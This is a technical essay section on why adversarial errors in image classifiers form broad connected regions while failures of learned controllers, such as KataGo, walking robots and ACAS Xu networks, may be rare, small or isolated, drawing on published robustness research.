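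In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler mechanism that does not require pockets. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score adds $\epsilon m n$ to it. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so the score moves by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ if the weights are similar in size. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt{n}$ is 388, so the chosen change has about 388 times the effect of the random one. Because the score is a weighted sum, the model's errors fill the whole region on one side of a plane.

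Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for it to affect their errors. When they moved an image in the direction of the attack, the network's answer became wrong and stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. On adversarial examples that fooled both a deep network and a simple linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Separately trained models would be unlikely to share errors that occurred only at very precise locations.

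### Paths between images with the same label

A line through one image doesn't show whether the errors near different images are connected. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for connections directly. Their algorithm takes two images to which the network gives the same label and searches for a path along which that label never changes:

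1. It takes the midpoint between the two images. If the network labels the midpoint differently, the algorithm makes the smallest change it can find that restores the label.
2. It connects the midpoint to both images with straight lines and tests points along them.
3. If any of these points has a different label, it repeats the procedure on each half.

Fawzi and colleagues ran this path-finding algorithm on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs with the same label, a photograph and an adversarial example made from another class, and a photograph and an altered random image. The algorithm found a path inside the region for every pair. The straight line between two photographs stayed inside about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside. The regions are therefore connected but not convex.

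A thousand successes can't rule out small islands. If each class had one island that held a share $s$ of its photographs, a random pair would be separated with probability $2s(1-s)$. The $3/N$ rule bounds this probability at about 0.3%, which excludes only islands with more than about 0.15% of a class's photographs.

How far this applies to failure regions depends on the failure criterion. If an attacker wants the network to label a picture of a dog "puma", every input labelled "puma" counts as a success, including pictures of real pumas. The failure region is then the whole region the network labels "puma", and the second set-up suggests that a real puma and a disguised dog lie in the same connected component of it. But the experiment doesn't show that the network's mistakes are connected to each other. A path from the disguised dog to a real puma goes from incorrectly labelled inputs to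 correctly labelled ones, so two groups of mistakes might be connected only by paths through correctly labelled pumas.

### How straight the paths are

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took pairs of photographs that GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, assigned to the same class with near certainty. They found the image on the straight line between each pair where the network's confidence in that class was lowest. They then adjusted that image, moving only at right angles to the line, until the confidence was high again.

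The predicted probability of the class then stayed above 99.9% along a path of two straight segments through the adjusted image. In the main example, the adjustment was at most 1% to 5% of the brightest pixel value, so the path was very nearly straight.

Paths to adversarial examples needed more segments than paths between photographs. Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs of one photograph and one adversarial example. The lowest probability of the shared class along the straight line between the two images had a median of about 17% for two photographs and 0.25% when one image was adversarial. Bent paths still reached the adversarial examples they tried to connect.

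Some adversarial examples do connect to the original image by a straight path that stays within one class. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started with a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved it towards a picture of another, such as a dog. At each step they removed the part of the move that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The result looked like the dog, but the network still classified it as a goose.

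On ResNet-50, these images differed from the target pictures by about two of the 255 brightness levels per value on average. The network's average confidence in "goose" was 96% along the straight line back to the goose. For ordinary targeted adversarial examples, the median confidence dropped to almost zero partway along the line. The goose region therefore has long straight arms that reach almost to pictures of other classes, but an ordinary attack usually ends elsewhere in the region.

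These arms are good news for a targeted boundary attack, although it still has to find the right one without gradients.

### Tests on newer networks

CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are old designs, and later networks might divide the input space differently. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its average confidence along the straight lines was 94%. A version trained to resist attacks averaged 73% along the lines, close to its 76% confidence on the original photographs.

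In the 2025 version of their paper, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues added a vision transformer with standard training and got results like those for GoogLeNet. More recent transformers, with heavier pretraining and regularisation, were less certain about every photograph and could not meet the 99.9% standard. The researchers could still connect the images they tried, but typically needed three or more segments. They describe these experiments as not extensive, so there is less evidence for recent networks.

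*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* reports evidence that classifiers' regions are simply connected, meaning that any loop inside a region can shrink to a point without leaving it. This is a stricter property than being connected. A region shaped like a picture frame is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the opening can't shrink to a point. A boundary attack only needs a path through the region, so it could work in either kind.

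The regions may be connected even without training. Vrabel and colleagues connected two artificial images in an untrained network with four straight segments. They conjecture that the connectedness comes from geometry, and support this with percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells on a grid link up. On a two-dimensional grid, about 59% of the cells have to be filled before a cluster spans the grid. This threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because each cell has more neighbours. With 150,528 dimensions, even a rare label would form one huge cluster.

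Their argument treats the labels of neighbouring cells as independent, which they admit is unrealistic. They expect the similarity of neighbouring cells to make connections more likely, but haven't proved it.

### Two concentric spheres

Photographs have no exact definition, so nobody can calculate how likely a classifier is to get one wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses points in 500 dimensions instead. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

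After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. By the $3/N$ rule, its error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues then used gradients to search for errors, returning to the sphere after each step so that the correct answer stayed the same. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

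They also proved that errors have to be close in this task, whatever the network. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that the network gets wrong, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. The proof has three steps:

1. Among all error sets with share $\mu$, the one farthest from a random point on average is a cap, the part of the sphere that a plane cuts off.
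2. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The cap therefore begins at a height of $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt{n}$ above the centre.
3. Almost all points have a height near zero, so the average distance $d$ to the cap is about the same as that height.

This gives, approximately,

$$d \le \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

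In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% means the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million raises that limit only to 0.23. The number of dimensions matters much more. With fewer than 100, the same search found no errors on networks trained in the same way.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the networks' errors were about as far from random points as the limit allows. This suggests that the errors form one or a few broad regions, because the same share of errors scattered over the sphere would be closer to most points.

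### A rare but connected error region

One of the three designs is simple enough to work out the shape of its failure region exactly. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which after a rotation consists of the points where $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$. The network makes errors on the inner sphere if any $\alpha_i$ is above 1, and on the outer sphere if any is below $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range between these two values, but 20 million random tests found no errors. The paper gives the error rate as $10^{-20}$ in one place and $10^{-11}$ in another.

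A short argument shows that errors this rare can still be connected. A point on the inner sphere fails if

$$\sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)\, z_i^2 > 0.$$

Only the bad coordinates, those with $\alpha_i > 1$, add to this sum. A failing point therefore still fails if all its other coordinates shrink and the point is rescaled to stay on the sphere. Every failing point can move continuously this way until only its bad coordinates are nonzero. The points with only bad coordinates all fail, and they form a connected sphere if there are at least two such coordinates.

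The same reasoning applies to the outer sphere and the coefficients that are too low. With 325 bad coefficients, at least one of the two spheres has 163 or more of them, so all the errors on that sphere belong to a single component, which is small and not isolated.

The limit for spheres doesn't necessarily apply to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't require errors to be this close, so something about the trained network must contribute.

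### The half-space relation

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates the error rate on noisy copies of an image to the distance from the image to the nearest error. The relation is exact if the boundary is a plane, so that the errors fill a half-space.

Let $x_0$ be the original image and $d$ its distance from the plane. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, and call the whole noise vector $z$. Only the part of $z$ that points straight at the plane can push the image across it. If $w$ is the unit vector in that direction, then $w^\top z$ is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many inputs there are. The error rate is

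$$\mu = P(w^\top z \ge d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The length of the noise vector, by contrast, grows with the number of inputs $n$. It is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or $388\sigma$ for an image of 150,528 numbers.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Length of the noise divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.33\sigma$ | 167 |
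| 1 in a million | $4.75\sigma$ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.00\sigma$ | 65 |

A classifier that misclassifies one noisy copy in a million thus has an error 82 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. The noise spreads its length over 150,528 directions, while an attack can put all of its length into the direction of the nearest error. Reducing the error rate increases the distance to that error only slowly. Doubling the distance from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.66\sigma$ requires reducing the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

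Ford and colleagues checked the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient attack. Most distances were close to the predicted $2.33\sigma$. The largest deviation was in a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, where the errors were farther away than predicted. An MNIST network trained in a similar way did not fit the relation, because it resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise.

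In one example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added to copies of a panda photograph, and the classifier labeled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The half-space relation predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. This error and one from random noise belonged to the same connected region in a flat slice through both of them and the photograph. An attack that accepted any wrong class found a much closer error at 0.024, so a calculation for one wrong class can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

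### Most noisy images, but not a chosen image

If the boundary isn't flat, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still gives an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy image to an error. For any error set with probability $\mu < 1/2$ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance equals this bound when the error set is a half-space. For an error rate of one in a million, at least half of the noisy images are within $4.75\sigma$ of an error, and the general form of the inequality puts at least 99% within $7.1\sigma$.

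The inequality does not bound the distance from the original image to the nearest error, because the original is a single point with zero probability under the noise. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere inside a ball around $x_0$ and wrong everywhere outside it. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have lengths within a few $\sigma$ of $388\sigma$. A ball with a radius of about $391\sigma$ gives an error rate of one in a million. The median noisy image is then only about $3.4\sigma$ from an error, which satisfies the inequality, but the original is about $391\sigma$ away.

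The nearest error can also be much closer than $4.75\sigma$. A tiny ball of errors right next to the original image would add practically nothing to the error rate, because noise almost never lands there.

A boundary attack measures the distance from one chosen nominal input, so the inequality alone can't predict its result. The evidence that errors lie close to original images comes from experiments like those of Ford and colleagues, who found that real boundaries behave much like planes at this scale.

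### Off-manifold errors and tilted boundaries

A rival explanation is that attacks succeed by moving images off the data manifold, the thin part of the input space where realistic images lie, which can take only a very small change. Training provides no examples off the manifold, so the network's outputs there are largely unconstrained.

The best evidence comes from *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), which used an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary. Ordinary adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attack had to stay on the data manifold, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained were mostly hard cases near the correct boundary. Training with Gaussian noise, which thickens the manifold, had a similar effect.

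Leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation, because every error that Gilmer and colleagues' search found in the sphere task was on the manifold.

Boundary tilting is another possible reason, based on geometry, why off-manifold errors are so close to the images. If images hardly vary in some direction, the training data barely constrain how the boundary runs in that direction. The boundary can then tilt and pass close to many images while still separating the classes correctly.

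Gilmer and colleagues' constructions for MNIST show how strong this effect can be. The error set with an average distance of 6.59 was a half-space cut across the direction in which the digits vary most. Another half-space, cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance was 0.084. These error sets are artificial, so they show that tilting can bring rare errors very close, but not that it explains the errors of trained networks.

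Both accounts allow for broad error regions. An area that a network mislabels off the manifold can be huge, and a flat boundary stays flat when tilted, so the region beyond it can still be broad. The two accounts differ from Goodfellow and colleagues' mainly in their explanation of why the boundary is close, which matters more for preventing errors than for finding them.

### Why these regions suit boundary attacks

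A nearly flat boundary makes it easy to find a failing starting point. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the boundary is a plane at a distance of $4.75\sigma$ from the original image. An attacker would then need about a million random images on average to see one error. If the attacker raises the standard deviation to 0.095, which is $4.75\sigma$, the error rate becomes $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%, and the first error takes about six queries on average.

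That first error is about 37 from the original image, while the nearest error is 0.095 away. Both lie in the same half-space, so in principle the attack can move from one to the other without leaving the failure region.

A nearly flat boundary also helps during the search, because the Boundary Attack's sideways steps and HopSkipJump's estimate of the normal both work best there. Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary of two CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images and found it almost flat in most directions. The few curved directions were largely the same for different images, and the networks were especially vulnerable to changes in those directions.

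Increasing the noise works because a half-space takes up a larger share of the surroundings as the distance from the original input grows. If the only failures lie in a small ball, stronger noise soon overshoots it, and the chance of hitting a failure falls again.

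## Why controllers' failure regions can be small and isolated

Image classifiers make errors in broad, mostly connected regions. Controllers can fail much more rarely, and some of their failures seem to be isolated points surrounded by successes. Possible explanations are that training removes the failures that occur often during it, many controllers have few inputs, feedback corrects single mistakes, and a tiny change in the input sometimes changes the outcome abruptly. Several of these could apply to the same controller, and some explain only why failures are rare, not why they would be isolated.

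### Training removes the failures it meets

Reinforcement learning can correct a failure only if the failure happens during training. A failure with probability $p$ per episode happens about $pN$ times in $N$ episodes. The median humanoid controller of Uesato and colleagues failed once in 110,000 episodes, so doubling its 275,000 episodes of training would add only two or three failures to learn from.

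This argument is about a failure region's probability under the training distribution, not its volume. A region that rarely comes up in training can still fill a large part of the input space.

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with only 12 inputs. They trained five simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human took random steps on the other side of a road. The human couldn't cross the road, so it could affect a robot only by where it stood. Lim and Soh then trained new simulated humans to lower the robots' reward, using a method that needs the robots' behaviour and reward but not their weights.

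These humans often succeeded by loitering near an edge of the map, where the robot froze for the rest of the episode. Average rewards fell by up to 126%, becoming negative because the robot receives a small penalty at every time step. Some of the trained humans were also effective against robots they hadn't trained against, so the robots shared at least some weaknesses.

A human who takes random steps covers little of the map. Lim and Soh trained new robots with humans who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps, and so covered much more of it. The new robots' lowest average reward against any adversary was 5.27 out of a possible 6. This fits the training explanation well, but Lim and Soh don't specify whether the adversaries had trained against the new robots or the old ones. Attacks trained against the old robots would be much easier for the new ones to resist.

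### Retraining walking robots

If the remaining failures are those that training missed, training on them should remove them. Shi and colleagues tried this on four-legged robots. Their adversaries could run the controller in simulation and had access to its observations, but not to its weights or gradients.

In the simplest test, the adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. It toppled the robot, and Shi and colleagues retrained the controller on the attack. A new adversary that could push in both directions toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first couldn't. The second adversary had more freedom, so it probably used a weakness that was there before the retraining.

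Another test began with a controller trained without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining made the robot resist leftward pushes, but a second adversary could still topple it with the mirror-image push to the right. A second round of retraining fixed that weakness too.

Shi and colleagues also retrained the controller that had won the underground robotics contest, replacing its usual random disturbances with a learned attack 5% of the time. New adversaries couldn't topple it, even with false orientation readings of up to 5 degrees instead of 3. On four kinds of terrain, its average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

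This is the best evidence here that retraining can remove failures without harming a controller's ordinary performance, but it doesn't show that none are left. Each adversary tends to settle on one strategy, so a few unsuccessful attacks can miss other weaknesses. The adversaries also never altered the 208 measurements of surrounding ground height that the controller uses.

In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues measured how much force an adversary needed to topple three versions of a simpler controller. Training with random pushes raised the required force, and retraining on attacks raised it further on difficult terrain. New adversaries could still topple every version, so retraining had moved the failure boundary outwards without removing the failure region.

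### Retraining Go programs

The longest record of repeated attacks and retraining comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. A Go program acts in a closed loop, because each move changes the board and the opponent's reply, although it does not control a physical system. The opponent's moves correspond to a disturbance sequence, and a lost game counts as a failure.

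In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any board position, but they had no access to its weights or gradients. They still had more information than a decision-based attacker gets, because the network outputs a probability for every move.

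Gleave and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. They fixed this with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary. This one let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo rated such rings as almost impossible to capture and defended them too late.

KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The ring attack, usually called the cyclic attack, won 96% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned to carry it out without a computer.

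KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network with several months of this training beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, without any search. But new adversaries, with the same access as before, still beat the retrained program. The table gives results from Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

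| Program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
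| Transformer network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps the defender. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

In the nine-round test, Tseng and colleagues alternated between retraining the program against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the retrained program. With some search, the final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but it remained weak against new ones. The separate adversary in the table used less than 5% of the program's training compute, but its success depended on limited search, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

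The successful cyclic attacks look much alike to a person. They differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A beginner can learn to defend against all of them. The program learned to defend against the versions it had seen but did not learn the general rule.

In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn how to handle them. Once a few tenths of a percent of training games began from such positions, the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months.

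Wu also suspected that the type of network was a cause of the errors. To judge whether a group is safe, a player counts the empty points next to it. A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points in each layer, so it might count by passing running totals from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the totals could keep circulating, and the network could count the same points repeatedly. Many of the errors disappeared when Wu edited the position to break the ring.

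Tseng and colleagues tested the second part of this idea by training a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. It lost to the cyclic attack too, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. The shortage of training examples remains a plausible reason for both programs' weakness.

The gift attack also exploits a rare exception. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games. KataGo's developer reported in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the repetition rule applies.

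These results support the training explanation, but they don't show that the failure region is small in volume. The developer says there are combinatorially many possible ring positions and that many flaws remain among them. These positions are rare in ordinary play, but an adversary can create one in almost every game.

The tests stop at the network of May 2024, so they don't cover the new, very strong network that the KataGo project adopted in April 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quotes the eight-time world champion Ke Jie as saying that deliberately silly play can now beat the best programs, but this was a livestream remark rather than a test.

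The same thing can happen outside games and robots. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a graph neural network that decodes errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut one attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weak point.

### Few inputs leave room for distant failures

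As with images, if the boundary is flat and the failure rate under normal noise is one in a million, the nearest failure is $4.75\sigma$ from the nominal input. But with four inputs the typical length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, is only $2\sigma$, so the nearest failure is more than twice as far away as a typical noisy input. Only about one noisy input in 6,600 is at least $4.75\sigma$ from the nominal input, and most of those lie in harmless directions.

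| Input | Numbers | Typical noise length | Divided by distance to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole start | 4 | $2\sigma$ | 0.42 |
| Humanoid start | 47 | $6.9\sigma$ | 1.4 |
| One force per step, 500 steps | 500 | $22\sigma$ | 4.7 |
| Four sensor errors per step, 500 steps | 2,000 | $45\sigma$ | 9.4 |
| Four Atari frames | 28,224 | $168\sigma$ | 35 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | $388\sigma$ | 82 |

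At about 23 inputs, the distance to a rare failure equals the size of ordinary noise. With fewer inputs, the failure is farther away than that. With many more, an attacker can cause the same failure with a change much smaller than ordinary noise.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is also less useful when the input has few dimensions. It guarantees that half of all noisy inputs lie within $4.75\sigma$ of a failure, which is a strong result for photographs, where two noisy copies are typically $549\sigma$ apart. In four dimensions, two such copies are typically only $2.8\sigma$ apart, so the guarantee adds almost nothing.

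When a controller has few inputs, a small, isolated region of failures can also have a noticeable probability. In four dimensions, a ball of failures with a radius of $0.09\sigma$, centred $2\sigma$ from the nominal input, has a probability of about one in a million. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, even a ball centred on the original would need a radius of about $385\sigma$ to have the same probability. If random noise causes errors in an image classifier at a measurable rate, those errors can't all be in a few tiny balls, whereas the failures of a controller with few inputs can be.

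This only shows what can happen in few dimensions. A flat-sided region that extends to infinity can have the same probability as the tiny ball. Lim and Soh's robots also show that a controller with few inputs can still be unsafe.

### When a controller resembles an image classifier

Camera-based controllers and long disturbance sequences belong in the lower half of the table. If their failure boundaries are roughly flat, rare failures should lie close to normal operation, as they do for image classifiers. Learned pushes made Shi and colleagues' simple walking controller fall, while random pushes within the same force limits never did. This result is consistent with a flat boundary but doesn't test for one.

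The number of dimensions in the search space depends on how many quantities the tester varies, however many inputs the network receives. If the tester varies only an aircraft's starting position, its heading and the time of day, the space has just a few dimensions, even though the network still receives thousands of pixels. Changing every pixel would mean searching thousands of dimensions.

Disturbance sequences can also have fewer effective dimensions than their number of steps suggests. For example, holding each force on a cart for 25 steps lowers the typical norm of the noise from $22\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$. A gust of wind lasting several seconds has a similar effect.

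### Feedback and runs of bad actions

Unlike a classifier, whose wrong answer is final, a controller can often recover from a wrong action. In Gymnasium's equations for a cart-pole that starts upright and at rest, after five pushes in the same direction, a controller can still stop the pole at a tilt of about 9 degrees if it then keeps pushing the other way. After six pushes, the pole passes 12 degrees whatever the controller does.

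The pole hardly moves in the fiftieth of a second between pushes, so a network that pushes the wrong way once may well do so again. A particular run of six wrong pushes may therefore be much more likely than the one in a trillion expected if the network pushed the wrong way 1% of the time, independently at each step. Feedback makes failures rare only if a wrong action tends to bring the system into states where the network acts correctly.

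### Each command sequence selects its own failures

Feedback can also divide a failure region into pieces. This follows from an argument that Bak and Tran use to prove that their backward search works on the ACAS Xu networks.

While an advisory stays the same, the drone turns at a constant rate. The effect of one second of flight on the positions and velocities of both aircraft is then multiplication by a matrix. For a sequence of advisories $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$, the matrices multiply to give

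$$A_\alpha = A_{\alpha_n} \cdots A_{\alpha_2} A_{\alpha_1}.$$

Every matrix in the product is invertible, so $A_\alpha$ is too. A small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories therefore becomes an ellipsoid with positive volume. If the whole ball ends in collision, a sufficiently fine grid has a cell that lies entirely inside the ellipsoid, and a backward search from that cell finds a real collision.

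The same matrices show how the failure region divides. Let $U$ be the set of collision states and $R_\alpha$ the set of starts from which the networks really issue the sequence $\alpha$. That sequence leads to a collision from the starts in $A_\alpha^{-1}U$, so the failure region is

$$F = \bigcup_\alpha \left( R_\alpha \cap A_\alpha^{-1} U \right).$$

Each sequence contributes its own set of failing starts. Some of these sets are empty, some touch and some are separate.

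A one-dimensional example shows how an isolated failure region can form. Suppose a drone's only coordinate is its sideways distance from an intruder's path. It makes two moves of 2 units each and collides if it ends within 0.5 units of the path. Two moves to the left cause a collision from any starting distance between 3.5 and 4.5 units.

Suppose the network outputs two moves to the left only from starts of 4.2 or more, and two to the right from smaller positive distances. The failures near this point then fill the interval from 4.2 to 4.5. A drone that starts above 4.5 gets the same commands but stops short of the path, while one that starts below 4.2 gets different commands and moves away. If those different commands also led to a collision, the failures would continue across 4.2 as one region.

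For the real aircraft, with fixed speeds and headings, changing the advisories only shifts the drone's final position. Each sequence of advisories therefore has a disc of dangerous starting positions, 1,000 feet across, but only the positions inside $R_\alpha$ lead to failure. The distance between discs depends on how far one advisory moves the drone.

A one-second strong turn changes the drone's heading by 3 degrees. If the later advisories stay the same, 40 seconds later the drone is about 280 feet from where it would have been at 133 feet per second, or about 2,000 feet at 964 feet per second. The discs for the sequences with and without the turn overlap at the lower speed but not at the higher one. This may partly explain why most of the collisions that random testing found involved slow drones, with only thin groups of failures at higher speeds. But sequences that differ only in the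 last few seconds have overlapping discs at either speed, so the pieces could still form connected chains.

The argument also works without matrices, as in the cart-pole, where every sequence of left and right pushes moves the starting states smoothly. It doesn't apply directly to a controller with continuous actions, because neighbouring starts get slightly different commands instead of sharing one sequence. Its failure region can still have several parts if the closed loop brings distant starts to the same failing state.

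### Jumps in the input

When an intruder passes directly behind the drone, the angle input to the ACAS Xu networks jumps between −180 and 180 degrees. The encoding does not make the networks give similar advice on the two sides of the jump.

In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the advised turn changed direction at such a jump a few seconds before the collision. They call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Failures like this would be rare, because the intruder has to cross the line behind the drone at a specific moment.

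A jump isn't enough to cause a collision, though. Bak and Tran also proved that the quantized version avoids collision when the drone flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, even though the same jump exists at those speeds. A tester could check the jump's role more directly by retraining the network with the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs, since these don't jump.

### Sensitive dynamics

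Small differences in the starting state can also grow during an episode without any jump in the input. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1$, measures the rate of growth. If two runs start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, then for as long as the distance stays small, it is after $t$ steps roughly

$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda_1 t}.$$

Nearby runs come together if the exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. The exponential separation can last until the difference between runs is as large as the system's normal range of movement. A system is chaotic if its runs stay within such a range but separate in this way.

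Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents of controllers trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. On two cart-pole tasks with four state variables, the SAC and TD3 controllers were stable and the Dreamer V3 controllers were mildly chaotic. On walking and running tasks with 18 state variables, all three methods produced chaotic behaviour. The exponent was zero in every task when no controller acted, so the controllers contributed to the chaos. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the measured exponent also depends on the physical system, its damping and how many of its joints have motors.

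The differences can grow quickly. For Dreamer V3 on a walking task, the exponent was 0.16 per step, which multiplies a small difference by about 3,000 in 50 steps. If a controller failed only within a one-degree range of some angle at step 50, the corresponding range at the start could be as narrow as 0.0003 degrees.

Chaos contributes to failures only when some of the diverging runs end badly. The Dreamer V3 controllers, for example, were chaotic on the cart-pole balancing task but still earned an average of 979 points out of 1,000, because the pole kept moving within a small range around its upright position.

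It also explains narrow failure regions better than isolated ones. In the chaotic systems that Young and Pugeault measured, differences grow in some directions and shrink in others. A failure region could therefore be like a sheet, extremely thin in one direction and long in another. It would have a small volume but still be connected.

Young and Pugeault added a penalty on diverging predictions to Dreamer V3's training. On a standing task, this reduced the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065 and barely changed the reward. The controllers trained with the penalty were also more robust to noisy observations in four of six tasks. They measured rewards rather than failure regions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty removed small failure regions, merged regions or split them.

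### Objections to "small and isolated"

When a search finds only a few separate failures, that may reflect how the search works more than how the failure region is shaped. KataGo's developer expects any one adversary to settle on one or two flaws, more or less by chance, and to miss the many others. Shi and colleagues' adversaries also tended to find one strategy per run. When Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's reward, it found other kinds of failure, including the robot's body hitting its own leg and a knee motor exceeding its limit.

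Selection can have a similar effect on size, as with the rarely failing controllers that Lin and colleagues chose to study.

Plots can also make one region look like several. Young and Pugeault plotted a walking controller's total reward against how far they shifted its starting state in one fixed direction. The reward swung sharply between high and low values, so if low reward counts as failure, the plot contains many separate failing intervals. These intervals could all belong to one region, because the plot follows a single line through an 18-dimensional space, and a folded sheet of failing states could cross that line many times.

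Hard tasks also produce large blocks of failures, like those Lin and colleagues found near the most difficult starts. When failures are as common as in some of Xu and colleagues' tests, there is little reason to expect any one of them to be isolated.

Controllers that aren't trained can also have failures that random tests miss. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of learned attack on a walking controller that plans its movements from an explicit model of the robot's physics. The attack made the simulated robot fall, even though the controller had no training that could have removed common failures and left rare ones.
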